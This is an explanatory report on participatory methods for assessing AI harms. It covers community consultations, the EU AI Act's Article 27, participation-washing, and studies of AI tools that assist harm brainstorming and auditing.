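The organisers of a consultation about FAccT, a yearly academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, kept unusually close to participants' own words. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes how six people at the 2025 conference wrote 33 statements about what FAccT is and should be. The organisers put these on Polis, the online voting tool that the Leiden health workshop also used. Over the next five weeks, 128 people voted on the statements and added more. Although the consultation wasn't about an AI system, its organisers had the same task as workshop organisers who have to turn participants' notes into a report for leaders.

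They removed two incomplete or unintelligible statements, found no near-duplicates and kept the remaining 59. The report for the conference's leaders separated practical proposals from broad aspirations, and points of agreement among voters from points of division. It also included the statements and votes, so leaders can check the summary against them. This is good practice and adds only a few pages.

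The Polis votes showed no agreement among the members to refuse corporate funding, which corrected a misleading impression from a meeting during the conference. Someone at the meeting raised concerns about the funding and received a standing ovation, and a leader in the room could easily have concluded that the members wanted to refuse the money.

Some of the votes are hard to act on, though. One statement proposed minimising sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees. It drew 72% disagreement, one of the clearest results in the report. But those who disagreed may have wanted to keep the sponsors, the financial support, or both, so the result is a poor guide to what the leaders should do about sponsorship. Organisers should split such statements before the vote.

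Another proposal was for FAccT to run local meetups for people who can't get a visa. Seventy-one per cent agreed, nobody disagreed and the rest passed. The voters did not have to say who would organise the meetups or what the conference should give up to pay for them. One participant similarly said in a statement that it is easy to vote for judgements about a conference and harder to organise one that satisfies them all. Naming someone responsible for each popular proposal and giving a rough cost would address part of this objection.

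Later statements also received fewer votes, because only nine of the 128 participants came back to vote on new ones. A leader who compares vote totals will overlook late ideas. Percentages are better, as long as the report also gives the number of voters.

Dudy and colleagues agreed the report's format with FAccT's leaders and sent them a draft. Participants did not help to edit it, and the organisers could offer no clear commitment that anyone would act on it. As in most participatory AI projects, participants gave advice but did not make the decisions. On Polis, more than half of the voters passed on whether FAccT does well at carrying out requests from earlier years, which suggests that many members don't know what happened to those requests. Dudy and colleagues recommend that the leaders respond publicly next time.

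### Changes made, promised and not reported

The clearest changes come from projects in which the organisers worked closely with the developers. *Localising AI for crisis response* summarises a year-long project by Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, with the Nepal and Cameroon Red Cross. The Nepal team built a prototype that predicts which non-food aid items different kinds of households will need after a crisis. The Cameroon prototype let Red Cross volunteers check rumours about COVID-19 by text message and receive advice on how to respond.

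Peach and Berditchevskaia, two of the project's leaders, report in *Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI* that the Nepal team removed ethnicity from the model's inputs as a result of community workshops. This is a definite change to an AI system, and few other workshops have demonstrably led to one. Like other rules about inputs, removing ethnicity doesn't guarantee fair predictions, since a household's region may reveal much the same information. It could also make predictions worse for a group with distinct needs. To check for either problem, the team would have to compare its predictions with what families in each group actually needed.

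Peach and Berditchevskaia report that volunteers in Cameroon found a blind spot in how the model worked, but they don't say whether anyone fixed it.

Both tools were prototypes, which probably helped. A team can quickly drop an input from a prototype, but a change to SPARRA would affect doctors across Scotland who already rely on its scores. A team that wants participants to influence the model should therefore hold the workshop before the model is in use.

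Nesta's later work in Türkiye concerned a tool it had not built, the Red Cross's Automated Damage Assessment, which uses satellite images to identify damaged buildings after a disaster. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes two workshops in November 2024 with 24 residents of Antakya, where earthquakes in early 2023 reportedly brought down more than 80% of the buildings. The residents watched short animations about the tool, its limits and possible safety measures. They also questioned experts, discussed the risks and voted. One risk was that the tool would underestimate the damage in some places and people there would receive less than their fair share of help.

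Of the 24 residents, 22 were positive about using the tool in future disasters. The residents ranked staff training and continuous monitoring of the tool's effects as the most urgent safety measures. Some compared the tool with exhausted local responders who had been through the earthquake themselves, rather than with a perfect assessor. This comparison is fair, but the votes may also reflect how the organisers' animations presented the benefits and risks.

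Nesta used the results to draft an "AI Safety Label" for the tool. It summarises which risks the residents found acceptable, which safety measures they wanted and whether they thought organisations should use the tool. It also includes a technical evaluation, but this isn't independent because the Red Cross both developed the tool and evaluated it. Nesta reports no change to the tool or to staff training. The aid workers it consulted doubted that their organisations would adopt such a label unless donors strongly backed it or large organisations tried it first. Elrha's project page, *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders*, still describes the label as "conceptual".

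ECNL and SocietyInside describe two further trials of their own guide. In the first, Amsterdam was developing "scan bikes", which record public spaces for an image-recognition service. A citizen panel recommended visible lights and recognisable stickers, and the city added them. These make the bikes easier to notice but don't affect what they record. In the second, the online chat platform Discord consulted outside groups about models that detect abuse and harassment, especially of teenagers. At the end, the company said it would use the feedback in its products and report on the changes.

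| Project | What participants proposed or found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aid predictions in Nepal | Concern about ethnicity as an input | Change made: the team removed it |
| Scan bikes in Amsterdam | Lights and stickers | Change made: the city added them |
| Abuse detection at Discord | Feedback on the models | Change promised, along with a report on it |
| Social services department in England | Countermeasures for the most serious problems | In the project's plans |
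| Rumour checker in Cameroon | A blind spot in the model | No fix reported |
| Damage assessment in Antakya | Staff training and monitoring | No change reported |
| FAccT conference | Local meetups and other proposals | No change reported and no commitment |

A project with no reported change may still have changed something. The Cameroon team may well have fixed the blind spot without mentioning it. But the reports of success come from the organisations that ran the projects, which have reason to mention the changes they are proud of.

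The number of changes a team makes is also hard to interpret without knowing how many were requested. Participants had a great deal of influence if the team carried out both of their two recommendations, but very little if it carried out only the two cheapest of 20, and a brief account of either project could mention the same two improvements. Organisers could show the difference by publishing every recommendation with its outcome: done, promised by a certain date, refused with a reason, or no answer. They should also ask the developers which changes they had already planned before the workshop, because some would have happened anyway.

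### What obliges leaders to listen

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they put certain high-risk systems into use. The Act will not require them to ask the people affected. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must state how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer.

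Under *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and a few other deployers, such as banks that score people's creditworthiness. An ordinary company that uses AI to choose among job applicants doesn't have to carry out this assessment, even if its tool counts as high-risk.

The Act mentions consultation only in its recitals, the numbered explanations in its introductory part. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, so a deployer can write the assessment without meeting anyone affected. It must notify a public authority afterwards, but Article 27 does not require it to report back to the people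 it consulted.

Even this duty, set out in Article 27 of the EU AI Act, is not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, the third of which contains Article 27. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), confirms the new date.

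Article 27 doesn't require anyone to negotiate with affected people, so it gives them less than the Örebro rail workers had under the Swedish act of 1977, which at least made their employer negotiate.

Organisers can still use the article to get a leader's attention. Good workshop recommendations save work for a public body that has to list the affected groups and the specific harms, because they already include both. If the organisers learn which questions the body has to answer, they can arrange the results in the same order. The body may copy the harms into the assessment and consider the matter closed, so the same document should also include the proposed change, its owner and the dates.

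The guide from ECNL and SocietyInside goes much further than the Act, but it is voluntary. More than 300 people and groups contributed to it. Much of its advice on achieving a visible effect covers what organisers should do before they meet the participants. They should find a senior supporter, involve the departments that may have to act on the results, and settle who will respond to the recommendations, in what form and when. In the Discord trial, the organisers had the support of the chief legal officer and worked directly with the engineers.

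The guide also suggests charting colleagues by their influence and their support for the changes that may follow. Influential sceptics need attention early, because organisers are unlikely to learn why they object from a polite reply to the final report. If the head of recruitment opposes any change to the hiring tool because she has 3,000 applications to process by June, the organisers can look for a remedy that doesn't slow her down.

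After the workshop, the organisation should analyse the findings, tell participants what it will and won't do, listen to their reaction, make any further changes before release and evaluate the process with them. Listening to participants a second time is the most valuable step, since the applicant who stammers could then explain why extra time won't help. It also takes the most resources, because the organisation has to bring people back and may have to redo finished work.

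The pressure on companies to follow this advice comes mainly from the people they hope to invite, since no one will fine them for ignoring it. The guide is also meant to help civil society groups decide whether a consultation is worth their time. A charity for people who stammer could ask the employer who will respond to the recommendations, by what date, and whether that person has the authority to end the tool's use. If the employer can't say, the charity has a good reason to decline.

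## Who takes part, and how much power do they have?

In most projects, the organisers decide who hears about a consultation. A charity for people who stammer, for example, can question an employer about one only if it hears in time. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 participatory AI papers and found that project leads chose the participants in 74 of them, often based on assumptions about people's backgrounds. One researcher told them, "we just decided to start with the people we could easily contact", and admitted that this left out the people the project most wanted to benefit.

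People who do hear about a workshop may not be able to afford to attend. Suppose an evening session lasts two hours and pays £40, as the SPARRA workshops did. A mother who lives an hour away needs four hours of childcare at £10 an hour and a £6 bus ticket, so she loses £6 by attending. A salaried professional who attends in office hours loses nothing. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Gloria Washington of Howard University says that communities often get a say only after something has harmed them, and that they too often bear the costs in time and money. These costs grow when people attend repeatedly. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) quotes a workshop participant who thought monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

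### When almost nobody comes

Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, gives an unusually frank account of poor turnout. She ran three workshops on fairness in AI hiring tools, one for AI practitioners and two for young adults who weren't AI experts. The practitioners' session drew 14 people, and one of the youth sessions drew 11. Ten people registered for the other, but only one person was there when it was due to start. Three more arrived over the next forty minutes, but two of them hadn't registered, so at most two of the ten who signed up came.

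Turnout was probably low for several reasons. Munarini didn't pay participants, and this was the only session that wasn't part of a larger event. She also chose not to collect names or email addresses, because some people are wary of giving out their details when technology already tracks them. This protected their privacy but meant she couldn't send reminders. She suggests calendar files or anonymous replies as a compromise. One session isn't enough to tell which of these problems mattered most. At the same turnout, an organiser who wants 12 people would need about 60 registrations.

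Munarini replaced the planned small groups with a single conversation, in which people could speak at length about their own experiences. In the workshops, participants wrote suggestions in the form "A [person/role] should [action]", which resembles a user story but specifies who has to act. One suggestion was that candidates should be able to do the same interview in different formats, which might well help an applicant who stammers. A participant from the small session volunteered to help run the next one.

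Munarini concludes that the diversity of a group matters more than its size. That is reasonable for finding harms, since one person can notice a harm that 20 others would miss. It is less convincing for ranking them, because in a group of four, one person's arrival or absence can change the order.

### A lesson before the workshop

The European project MAMMOth was developing a toolkit to help data scientists find and reduce bias, and its researchers wanted to hear from people whom biased systems might harm. They worked with civil society organisations to hold six workshops in Spain, in Greece and online, with 59 people in total. The participants included migrants, unemployed people, early-career researchers from minorities, and women at risk of social exclusion, some of whom had suffered domestic violence.

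*Training in Co-Creation as a Methodological Approach to Improve AI Fairness* (Slesinger, Yalaz and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops that each began with a lesson on AI bias. The facilitators explored common misconceptions, such as the idea that AI is neutral, and gave everyday examples. In Spain, they showed that Google Translate gave "judge" a masculine ending and "nurse" a feminine one when translating longer passages from Catalan. Participants then discussed AI in home loans, identity checks or searches for academic papers.

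The facilitators all thought the lesson was key to an informed discussion, and one thought the workshop would have been impossible without it. Some participants hadn't known that banks use AI in financial decisions, so they could have said little about its risks. But every workshop included the lesson, so there is no way to compare discussions with and without it to see how much it helped. The participants in the academic search session were researchers, and they made some of the most specific points, noting that self-citations and duplicate copies of a paper can distort the results. They probably knew this from their own work.

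Training can also teach people to think like developers. After an hour of learning about datasets and error rates, a participant might suggest collecting better data and forget to ask why the bank needs the system. MAMMOth's trainers reduced this risk by leaving out most of the technical detail. One participant made a remark that few developers would use to describe their product: "Statistics is not about fairness, but about the majority and/or probability".

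But the lesson could also influence participants' answers, because facilitators explained how AI can reproduce discrimination and then asked who might suffer from it. In one workshop, participants agreed that white men would benefit most from AI credit scoring. They may be right, but the lesson had pointed them towards this answer. Slesinger and colleagues acknowledge that training may influence the results. One trainer found the material too negative about AI, although the other facilitators disagreed.

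Organisers can check for this by asking participants to write down their worries before the lesson and add any later ones in a different colour. MAMMOth's researchers could do something similar with their survey, which collected 171 responses according to *Altering Power Relations in Defining AI Fairness*. They also used the survey to recruit for the workshops, so people presumably answered it before being taught about bias.

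### What happens in the room

People often defer to whoever seems to know most. In the search-ranking workshops, participants at first accepted a manipulated result from a system they were there to audit. Professionals can hold back too. Mushkani and colleagues ran four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, and suspect that participants voiced less disagreement because they wanted to give acceptable answers.

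The workshop format can make inequalities between participants worse. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) draws on earlier research which found that design workshops carry cultural expectations that can further marginalise some people. For example, someone who reads slowly may have a lot to say about a benefits system but contribute little when the facilitator allows five minutes for sticky notes. Organisers could offer to write the notes for participants who would rather talk.

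The usual remedies for dominant speakers include a talking stick (only the person holding it may speak), voting and taking turns to facilitate. Mushkani and colleagues mention all of these but didn't test them. The advantage of smaller groups is more obvious, since a 50-minute activity gives four people about 12 minutes each to speak, but 12 people only about four. Organisers could easily test the other methods, for example by using a talking stick in half of their groups and timing how long each person speaks.

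Some participants also have to revisit painful experiences. A woman who has escaped a violent partner may know why an identity check is dangerous, but she shouldn't have to tell her story to be heard. MAMMOth's prepared cases let people discuss a harm without saying whether it had happened to them. Munarini recorded only the final presentations, and thinks this helped people to speak openly. But researchers then have to rely on notes for the rest, and can easily lose the details that make a concern useful to a developer.

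The facilitator's framing influences what people think they may say. Munarini's introduction covered hype and discrimination, but also a South African organisation's chatbot that people had helped to design. It included "Question Zero", which is whether an AI system is necessary at all. A facilitator who begins with "How can we improve this tool?" assumes that the tool is necessary.

### The charge of participation-washing

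Even a varied group in a well-run session has little power if someone else has already made the important decisions. Critics argue that the workshop then does harm by making those decisions look legitimate. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace this argument to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article on citizen participation, which ranked forms of participation on a ladder by how much power citizens had. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". Birhane and colleagues also describe how British colonial administrators in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which gave colonial rule an appearance of participation.

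An employer could do something similar without lying. Suppose it has already bought the hiring tool that counts pauses. It invites six disabled job-seekers to improve the wording of the rejection emails, adopts their suggestions and announces that disabled people helped to design its recruitment process. When an applicant who stammers complains about her score, the employer points to the workshop, which leaves her worse off than if it had never taken place.

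Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this kind of practice "participation washing" and argue that the problem starts well before any workshop. People already do much work for AI systems, often unpaid and without knowing it, for example when they identify pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask participants for consent, let them opt out and pay them.

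Sloane and colleagues also criticise short consultations. Some cities require participation workshops before they approve a building project, and experts can hold these without considering what people say. A law that merely required AI companies to hold workshops could easily have the same result. Sloane and colleagues contrast such consultation with long-term partnerships that aim at justice, but they doubt that these can work in companies whose business depends on extracting value from people's data. They also propose a public database of failed participation projects, where accounts like Munarini's would be useful.

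This is an argument from examples, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Delgado and colleagues' review gives a better idea.

| What the papers describe | Papers, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| The team worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
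| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero may reflect how Delgado and colleagues selected papers. They included only papers about the design of an AI system, so a paper about a workshop that persuaded a team to abandon AI at the start might not have qualified. The other figures are harder to explain this way. Participants had a say in the interface ten times as often as in the model, but a clearer interface does not correct an applicant's unfair score.

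The 12 authors they interviewed mostly wanted to give participants more power but had too little time and money, and managers had already set the goals. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that legislation had required some public agencies to use AI risk assessment tools, so people could discuss only how to use them.

Many teams saved time by using stand-ins. Teachers played children, for example, and actors played patients, much as SEEK's staff wrote on behalf of job-seekers. Other teams put design researchers between the participants and the developers. One interviewee on the technical side said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". A go-between can explain difficult ideas, but can also favour some participants without meaning to, and the developers have no way to notice.

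### What has changed since then

Lupetti and colleagues reviewed 26 articles published between 2019 and July 2025. They searched for research that mentioned participatory AI and had both "design" and "justice" in its abstract.

Some of the findings are encouraging. Most of the articles focus on participation while a team is still defining the problem, whereas participants in Delgado and colleagues' projects mostly joined after the team had decided the system's purpose. In four articles, researchers and participants worked together so closely that it is hard to tell the two apart. In San Diego, for instance, researchers served on the committees of a community coalition concerned with the city's "smart" streetlights, and community members contributed to the research. They made mock-ups of ways to use data from the streetlights, which were more useful for drawing attention to a misuse of public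 data than as designs.

The distribution of power seems to have changed less. The articles rarely discuss researchers' power over participants, and only eight include a statement about how the researchers' position might affect the work. Ten of the 26 offer mainly theory or methods. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that participatory work aimed at justice is still more an ambition than a reality.

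The two reviews can't establish a trend, because Lupetti and colleagues looked only for work on justice. The articles they reviewed should compare well with a general sample from any year, so their lack of discussion of power is more informative than their signs of progress. Lupetti and colleagues also say that most participants advise only on narrow choices, but they cite Delgado and colleagues for this rather than a new count.

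### Is two hours better than nothing?

One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended short sessions, saying that "participatory" often meant two hours but that this was "better than nothing". Good evidence supports this view where the aim is to find harms. Participants needed only one session to notice that a highly rated search program listed mostly European men as famous doctors. The Nepal Red Cross project removed ethnicity from its model after community workshops, and a family that gets a fairer share of aid as a result has little reason to care how much power the participants had.

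But this defence doesn't address the objection that a workshop can protect a bad decision. Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit people, strengthen those who already dominate a community, or replace something more meaningful. Whether a workshop benefits patients depends on what would have happened without it. Two hours is an improvement if nobody would otherwise have consulted them about a system, but they are worse off if they were about to campaign against the system and the workshop diverts them into choosing the colour of a warning label.

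Organisers can reduce this risk by stating in the invitation which decisions are still open and how much weight participants' views will carry. Delgado and colleagues recommend setting such specific goals for each project. For example, an employer that has already bought a hiring tool could invite people to "comment on the wording of our rejection emails", which few readers would mistake for an invitation to help design the tool.

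### Sharing decisions from the start

Community-based design answers the criticism more directly. In the National Academies' proceedings, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan describes moving from traditional participatory design to an approach that shares decisions with community members from the start. In her experience, involving them early makes it much more likely that people will anticipate harms before the technology is developed. Lupetti and colleagues describe one of her projects, in which academics, community leaders and activists joined working-class Detroiters to imagine alternative economic futures.

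If community members help to choose the problem, organisers can't be accused of consulting them too late. But the approach takes a lot of time, and the relationship may end when the funding does. Lupetti and colleagues recommend larger alliances with community groups, so that the work doesn't depend on one researcher's circumstances or energy. Funders also have considerable influence because, as Dillahunt notes, their requirements affect whom researchers engage with. Community leaders don't necessarily speak for everyone, either. For example, a residents' association might support cameras that its younger members fear.

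Mushkani and colleagues go further and propose participation throughout the life of a system. Citizens, specialists and developers would define the problem together, choose the data and type of model, check the system during development, test it before release and review it for as long as it is in use. Communities would also have a right of veto.

If it worked, this would address most of the criticism, because participants would have a say before the main decisions and could return when the system changed. However, it is still only a proposal. Mushkani and colleagues developed it from their workshops with 20 professionals and no lay citizens, so they didn't ask the public whether it wanted this larger role. They also didn't examine how a veto would fit with an organisation's existing lines of responsibility. In their account of the final phase, citizens' assemblies or standing committees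 "may recommend" suspending or retiring a system, which is much weaker than a veto.

Cost is also a problem. Monthly meetings for 12 people at £40 each would cost £5,760 a year, excluding childcare and travel. That is more than four times the total that participants in the SPARRA series received. A health service could afford this for an important system, but probably not for every tool it uses.

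### Can participants say no?

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises Sloane and colleagues' idea of justice as a lasting relationship in which communities help decide "if and how" a team should build a model. Most workshops deal only with the "how". Data & Society (2023) treats acting on people's refusal as one form of participation, and Birhane and colleagues add that declining to take part can be another.

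Asking "Question Zero" gives people permission to object. But Munarini's participants discussed an invented hiring system, so no employer had to respond if anyone thought the system unnecessary. In a real project, suppose a head of recruitment signs a £200,000 contract in March and holds a workshop in May. She can then accept an objection to the tool only by admitting that she has wasted the money. A workshop in January would cost the same and leave her free to agree with the objection. She could also promise in writing not to sign until she has answered any objection to buying the tool.

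A binding veto, which could stop a system for good, should belong to people who are accountable to everyone the system affects. It would be strange if four people who were free one evening could abolish SPARRA for every patient in Scotland, including those whom an early phone call keeps out of hospital. Birhane and colleagues also warn against treating participation as a substitute for democratic government and regulation. A small group of volunteers can still reasonably demand a pause and a public explanation.

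Workers have sometimes had that kind of power without a workshop. The Örebro rail union could demand a halt to ISA-KLAR because it represented the repair workers and negotiated for them. In the National Academies' proceedings, Thomas Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points to recent strikes by American screen actors and writers, which won limits on the use of AI. Patients and job-seekers rarely have such power, but some belong to charities or associations that can campaign, complain to a regulator or go to court. The facilitator could ask participants before they leave which of these organisations should receive a copy of their objections.

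## What does AI assistance add to a workshop, and what does it take away?

Organisers who can't hold monthly meetings may be tempted to give some of the work to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A model can prompt a group to consider harms or people it hasn't thought of, write stories that make developers take a harm seriously, or sort and summarise what participants said.

Researchers have mostly tested AI assistance on developers, designers and students who worked alone. The one study of groups recruited people with degrees and asked them to play the role of developers. None of the studies involved a workshop with affected people, such as patients or job-seekers, so they give only indirect evidence about how those people would respond.

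### Help for a group that is stuck

For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran 15 workshops in Cambridge, Oxford and London in June and July 2025. The 82 participants, in groups of four to seven, had 105 minutes to list a system's benefits and risks and propose remedies.

The first five workshops shaped the AI tool. Two groups worked without AI and then said what help they would have liked. The other three tried an early version, which posted its own idea on the group's Miro board every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". In the final version, the AI responded only when asked.

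Early on, participants wanted only a hint about a gap in their list. Later, they wanted the AI to refine ideas already on the board and group similar notes. At every stage, they wanted examples of real incidents, such as romance fraud involving chatbots. In practice, they mostly used the tool when they ran out of ideas or time. Many would have liked it to take over chores such as note-taking.

The other ten workshops tested the final version. Six groups discussed a chatbot companion and four discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half of the groups for each system had AI help. Some groups drew a futures wheel, in which participants start with a trend and repeatedly ask what would happen next. Others made an empathy map of what a particular person would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Two of the chatbot groups started with a blank board.

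| Kind of idea | Increase with AI, chatbot | Increase with AI, kidney system |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 134% | 22% |
| Risks | 20% | 10% |
| Remedies | 44% | 103% |
| All ideas | 48% | 41% |

These percentages are calculated from the study's counts. Govers and colleagues put the overall increase for the kidney system at 22%, which matches only the increase in benefits. The number of risks, which matters most to a workshop on harms, grew least. There were three groups on each side for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one talkative group could account for an increase of 10% or 20%.

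The AI wrote fewer than a quarter of the ideas in the groups that used it. If that share also holds for the chatbot groups alone, participants in those groups wrote at least 111 ideas for every 100 from the groups without AI, so the chatbot may have helped them think of more ideas of their own.

The researchers then paid people who worked in law or AI engineering to rate the ideas. The raters judged the chatbot risks from groups with AI somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more original. For the kidney system, they rated the risks from both sets of groups about equally plausible and severe, but found those from groups with AI more specific to the system.

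Govers and colleagues suggest that AI may be less useful where a task needs deep expertise. But their breakdown of participants lists nobody from the health or life sciences in the two kidney groups that used AI. A transplant nurse or a patient on dialysis might have built on the same suggestions or rejected them. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, and newer models would probably give better suggestions about medical risks, though they would still lack a particular patient's experience.

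Participants with AI help also became less anxious about the chatbot, more confident about assessing it and more willing to recommend it to a friend or relative. The researchers count these as improvements, but the chatbot hadn't changed. Organisers should worry if a harm workshop makes people feel better about a system that is as dangerous as before.

### Developers working alone

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is an early tool of this kind, built into the software that people use to write prompts for language models. It is for people who make AI applications this way, often without training in AI. It shows them news about similar applications that went wrong. It also draws an editable tree of possible uses, the people each use might affect and the harms those people might suffer.

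In a preliminary study with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts. In a later study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. This unaided ability is worth measuring because people may learn nothing from a tool that only supplies answers.

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer hands a plan to less technical colleagues. They formed six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer described a planned system, and the other two separately reviewed it for design choices that could cause harm. Each reviewer used three methods on different systems.

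| Method | Average number of problems found |
|---|---|
| Google Docs with a standard table for listing harms | 1.9 |
| AI LEGO with questions about each stage of development | 3.7 |
| AI LEGO with the same questions and AI-generated personas | 5.6 |

About half the improvement came from the middle version, which gave the reviewers no AI help. A workshop organiser can get a similar benefit from a printed list of questions, such as "Where does the data come from?" The personas added about two more problems per reviewer, but the study didn't compare them with personas written by people, which might have worked just as well. The researchers rated the problems found with AI LEGO as more likely to occur than those found with Google Docs, but no more severe.

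### Stories for people who think the issue isn't theirs

Many developers never look for harms. When Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a data scientist at one technology organisation about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*). Training and templates had done little to change such attitudes.

The researchers responded with "sticky stories", short AI-written accounts of harm designed to be surprising and memorable. In one, a company's maintenance system keeps delaying repairs to a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

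To generate the stories, the software takes a description of the developer's system, its purpose and a user story. It pairs types of harm with people whom the system might affect, including less obvious ones, such as film producers for a film recommender. A language model writes a story for each pair, then rewrites it to be less predictable. The software groups similar stories, samples from the smallest groups, adds concrete detail and picks the two most severe.

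Twenty-nine practitioners examined their own projects for harms, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or ordinary AI-written ones. Those given sticky stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first task and 16.6 on the second, while the others spent 7.5 and 8.3. The sticky-story group also found an average of 1.38 new categories of harm on the second task, compared with 0.31 for the other group. One participant, who worked on code generation, had listed no harms in the first task and called a story "very implausible", but then accepted that a code-generation tool could serve non-English code badly.

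Both groups read AI-written stories, so the comparison is good evidence that the kind of story matters. The evidence of lasting change is much weaker, because only nine people answered a survey two months later, and people who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply. Six of the nine had read sticky stories, and they reported changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection.

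Choosing the most severe and surprising stories also gives developers a distorted picture. A story about a benefits chatbot that wastes ten minutes of everybody's time would never be one of the final two. Some of the stories were too dramatic to relate to easily, and a developer who realises that one disaster was invented may dismiss the next real complaint.

A workshop already produces true accounts with the same qualities. The job-seeker's note about the hiring tool that counts his pauses, for example, is concrete, surprising and directly relevant to the tool's developers. With his permission, organisers could show them his note instead of an invented story. Nahar and colleagues did not test real accounts, so it would be useful to compare them with invented ones.

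### Who does what in an audit

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divide a whole audit between people and AI agents, rather than adding AI to one task. They adapted the steps from WeAudit, the website where students reported biased images.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of ways to make the system fail | An agent suggests, the auditor chooses |
| Read the system's replies and decide what to try next | The auditor |
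| Spot possible failures | An agent flags them, the auditor confirms or rejects |
| Write the report | An agent drafts, the auditor edits |
| Combine reports from many audits | An agent |
| Decide which findings matter | The practitioners responsible for the system |

In the first study, 71 students tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, spending 12 minutes with the agents and 12 without. The average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. But the students judged their own success, and with the agents they did this after seeing what the software had flagged. Some of the increase may therefore come from a change in what they counted as a failure.

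The students did much less checking than the table implies. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. When the software flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the software 96% of the time. Yet the software flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students counted only 51 as successful attacks, so it probably raised many false alarms. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

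A model could turn a patient's spoken worry into a user story in seconds, which would help people who find writing difficult, read slowly or are working in a second language. But if students on a university course rarely corrected a draft, a patient may be even less inclined to correct one that looks official. The facilitator could keep the patient's own words beside the draft and ask what is missing.

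### Anchoring on the machine's list

The agents also increased the average number of attack types each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. Even without AI, however, the students as a group tried every type at least once, so the agents spread known types of attack to more students without adding new ones.

In a workshop with several tables, similar help could lengthen each table's list but shorten the combined one. Suppose five tables each list ten harms, of which four appear at every table and six at only one. Together they have 34 different harms. With AI, each table lists 14 harms, of which ten appear at every table and four at only one, so the combined list falls to 30.

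These figures are invented. Park and colleagues leave open whether repeated use makes people's ideas more alike, but six of their students said that suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one began writing in a style similar to the AI's. The brainstorming tool could have a similar effect, because its instructions for giving hints contain the same ten examples for every group, including privacy breaches, hackers and government regulation. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people came up with themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do.

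The easiest safeguard is to have participants first write down the harms they can think of and ask the AI tool for hints only when they get stuck, as several of the brainstorming groups chose to do. Organisers should also leave time to discuss the tool's suggestions, since one participant said the group became less critical of it under time pressure.

The brainstorming tool put a symbol on every AI-written note. Organisers should keep such labels through to the final report, because a project leader needs to know whether the top-ranked harm happened to a participant or came from a model.

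### Sorting the notes

Grouping was the most useful feature of the brainstorming tool, and it could save facilitators hours between sessions. But the tool's instructions are to sort every risk into balanced groups of three to 15. If only one person mentions stammering, the tool has to put that note with at least two others, perhaps under the heading "communication problems". It keeps the original notes, but a busy reader may read only the headings.

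Human facilitators make the same mistake, as happened with the two speech harms that became a majority on an earlier board. Software makes it faster and may make the result look more objective. Organisers can allow groups that contain only one harm and let participants check the groups before voting, as with any merged harms. They also need participants' consent before sending their personal stories to an outside company's model.

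The audit software handles disagreement better. When an auditor and the AI reach different verdicts, the practitioners can see both verdicts and the original conversation. A workshop summary could similarly show any contradicting notes under each heading.

### Simulated participants

AI LEGO lets users describe a person, such as a teenage film fan, and ask GPT-4 how she would feel about a planned system. Reviewers said this helped them consider unusual cases and effects such as job losses, but two of them worried that the simulated reactions might be inaccurate. Wu and colleagues share this concern and warn that the personas may repeat biases in the model's training data and are unlikely to reveal problems rooted in lived experience. They don't consider the personas a substitute for real stakeholders.

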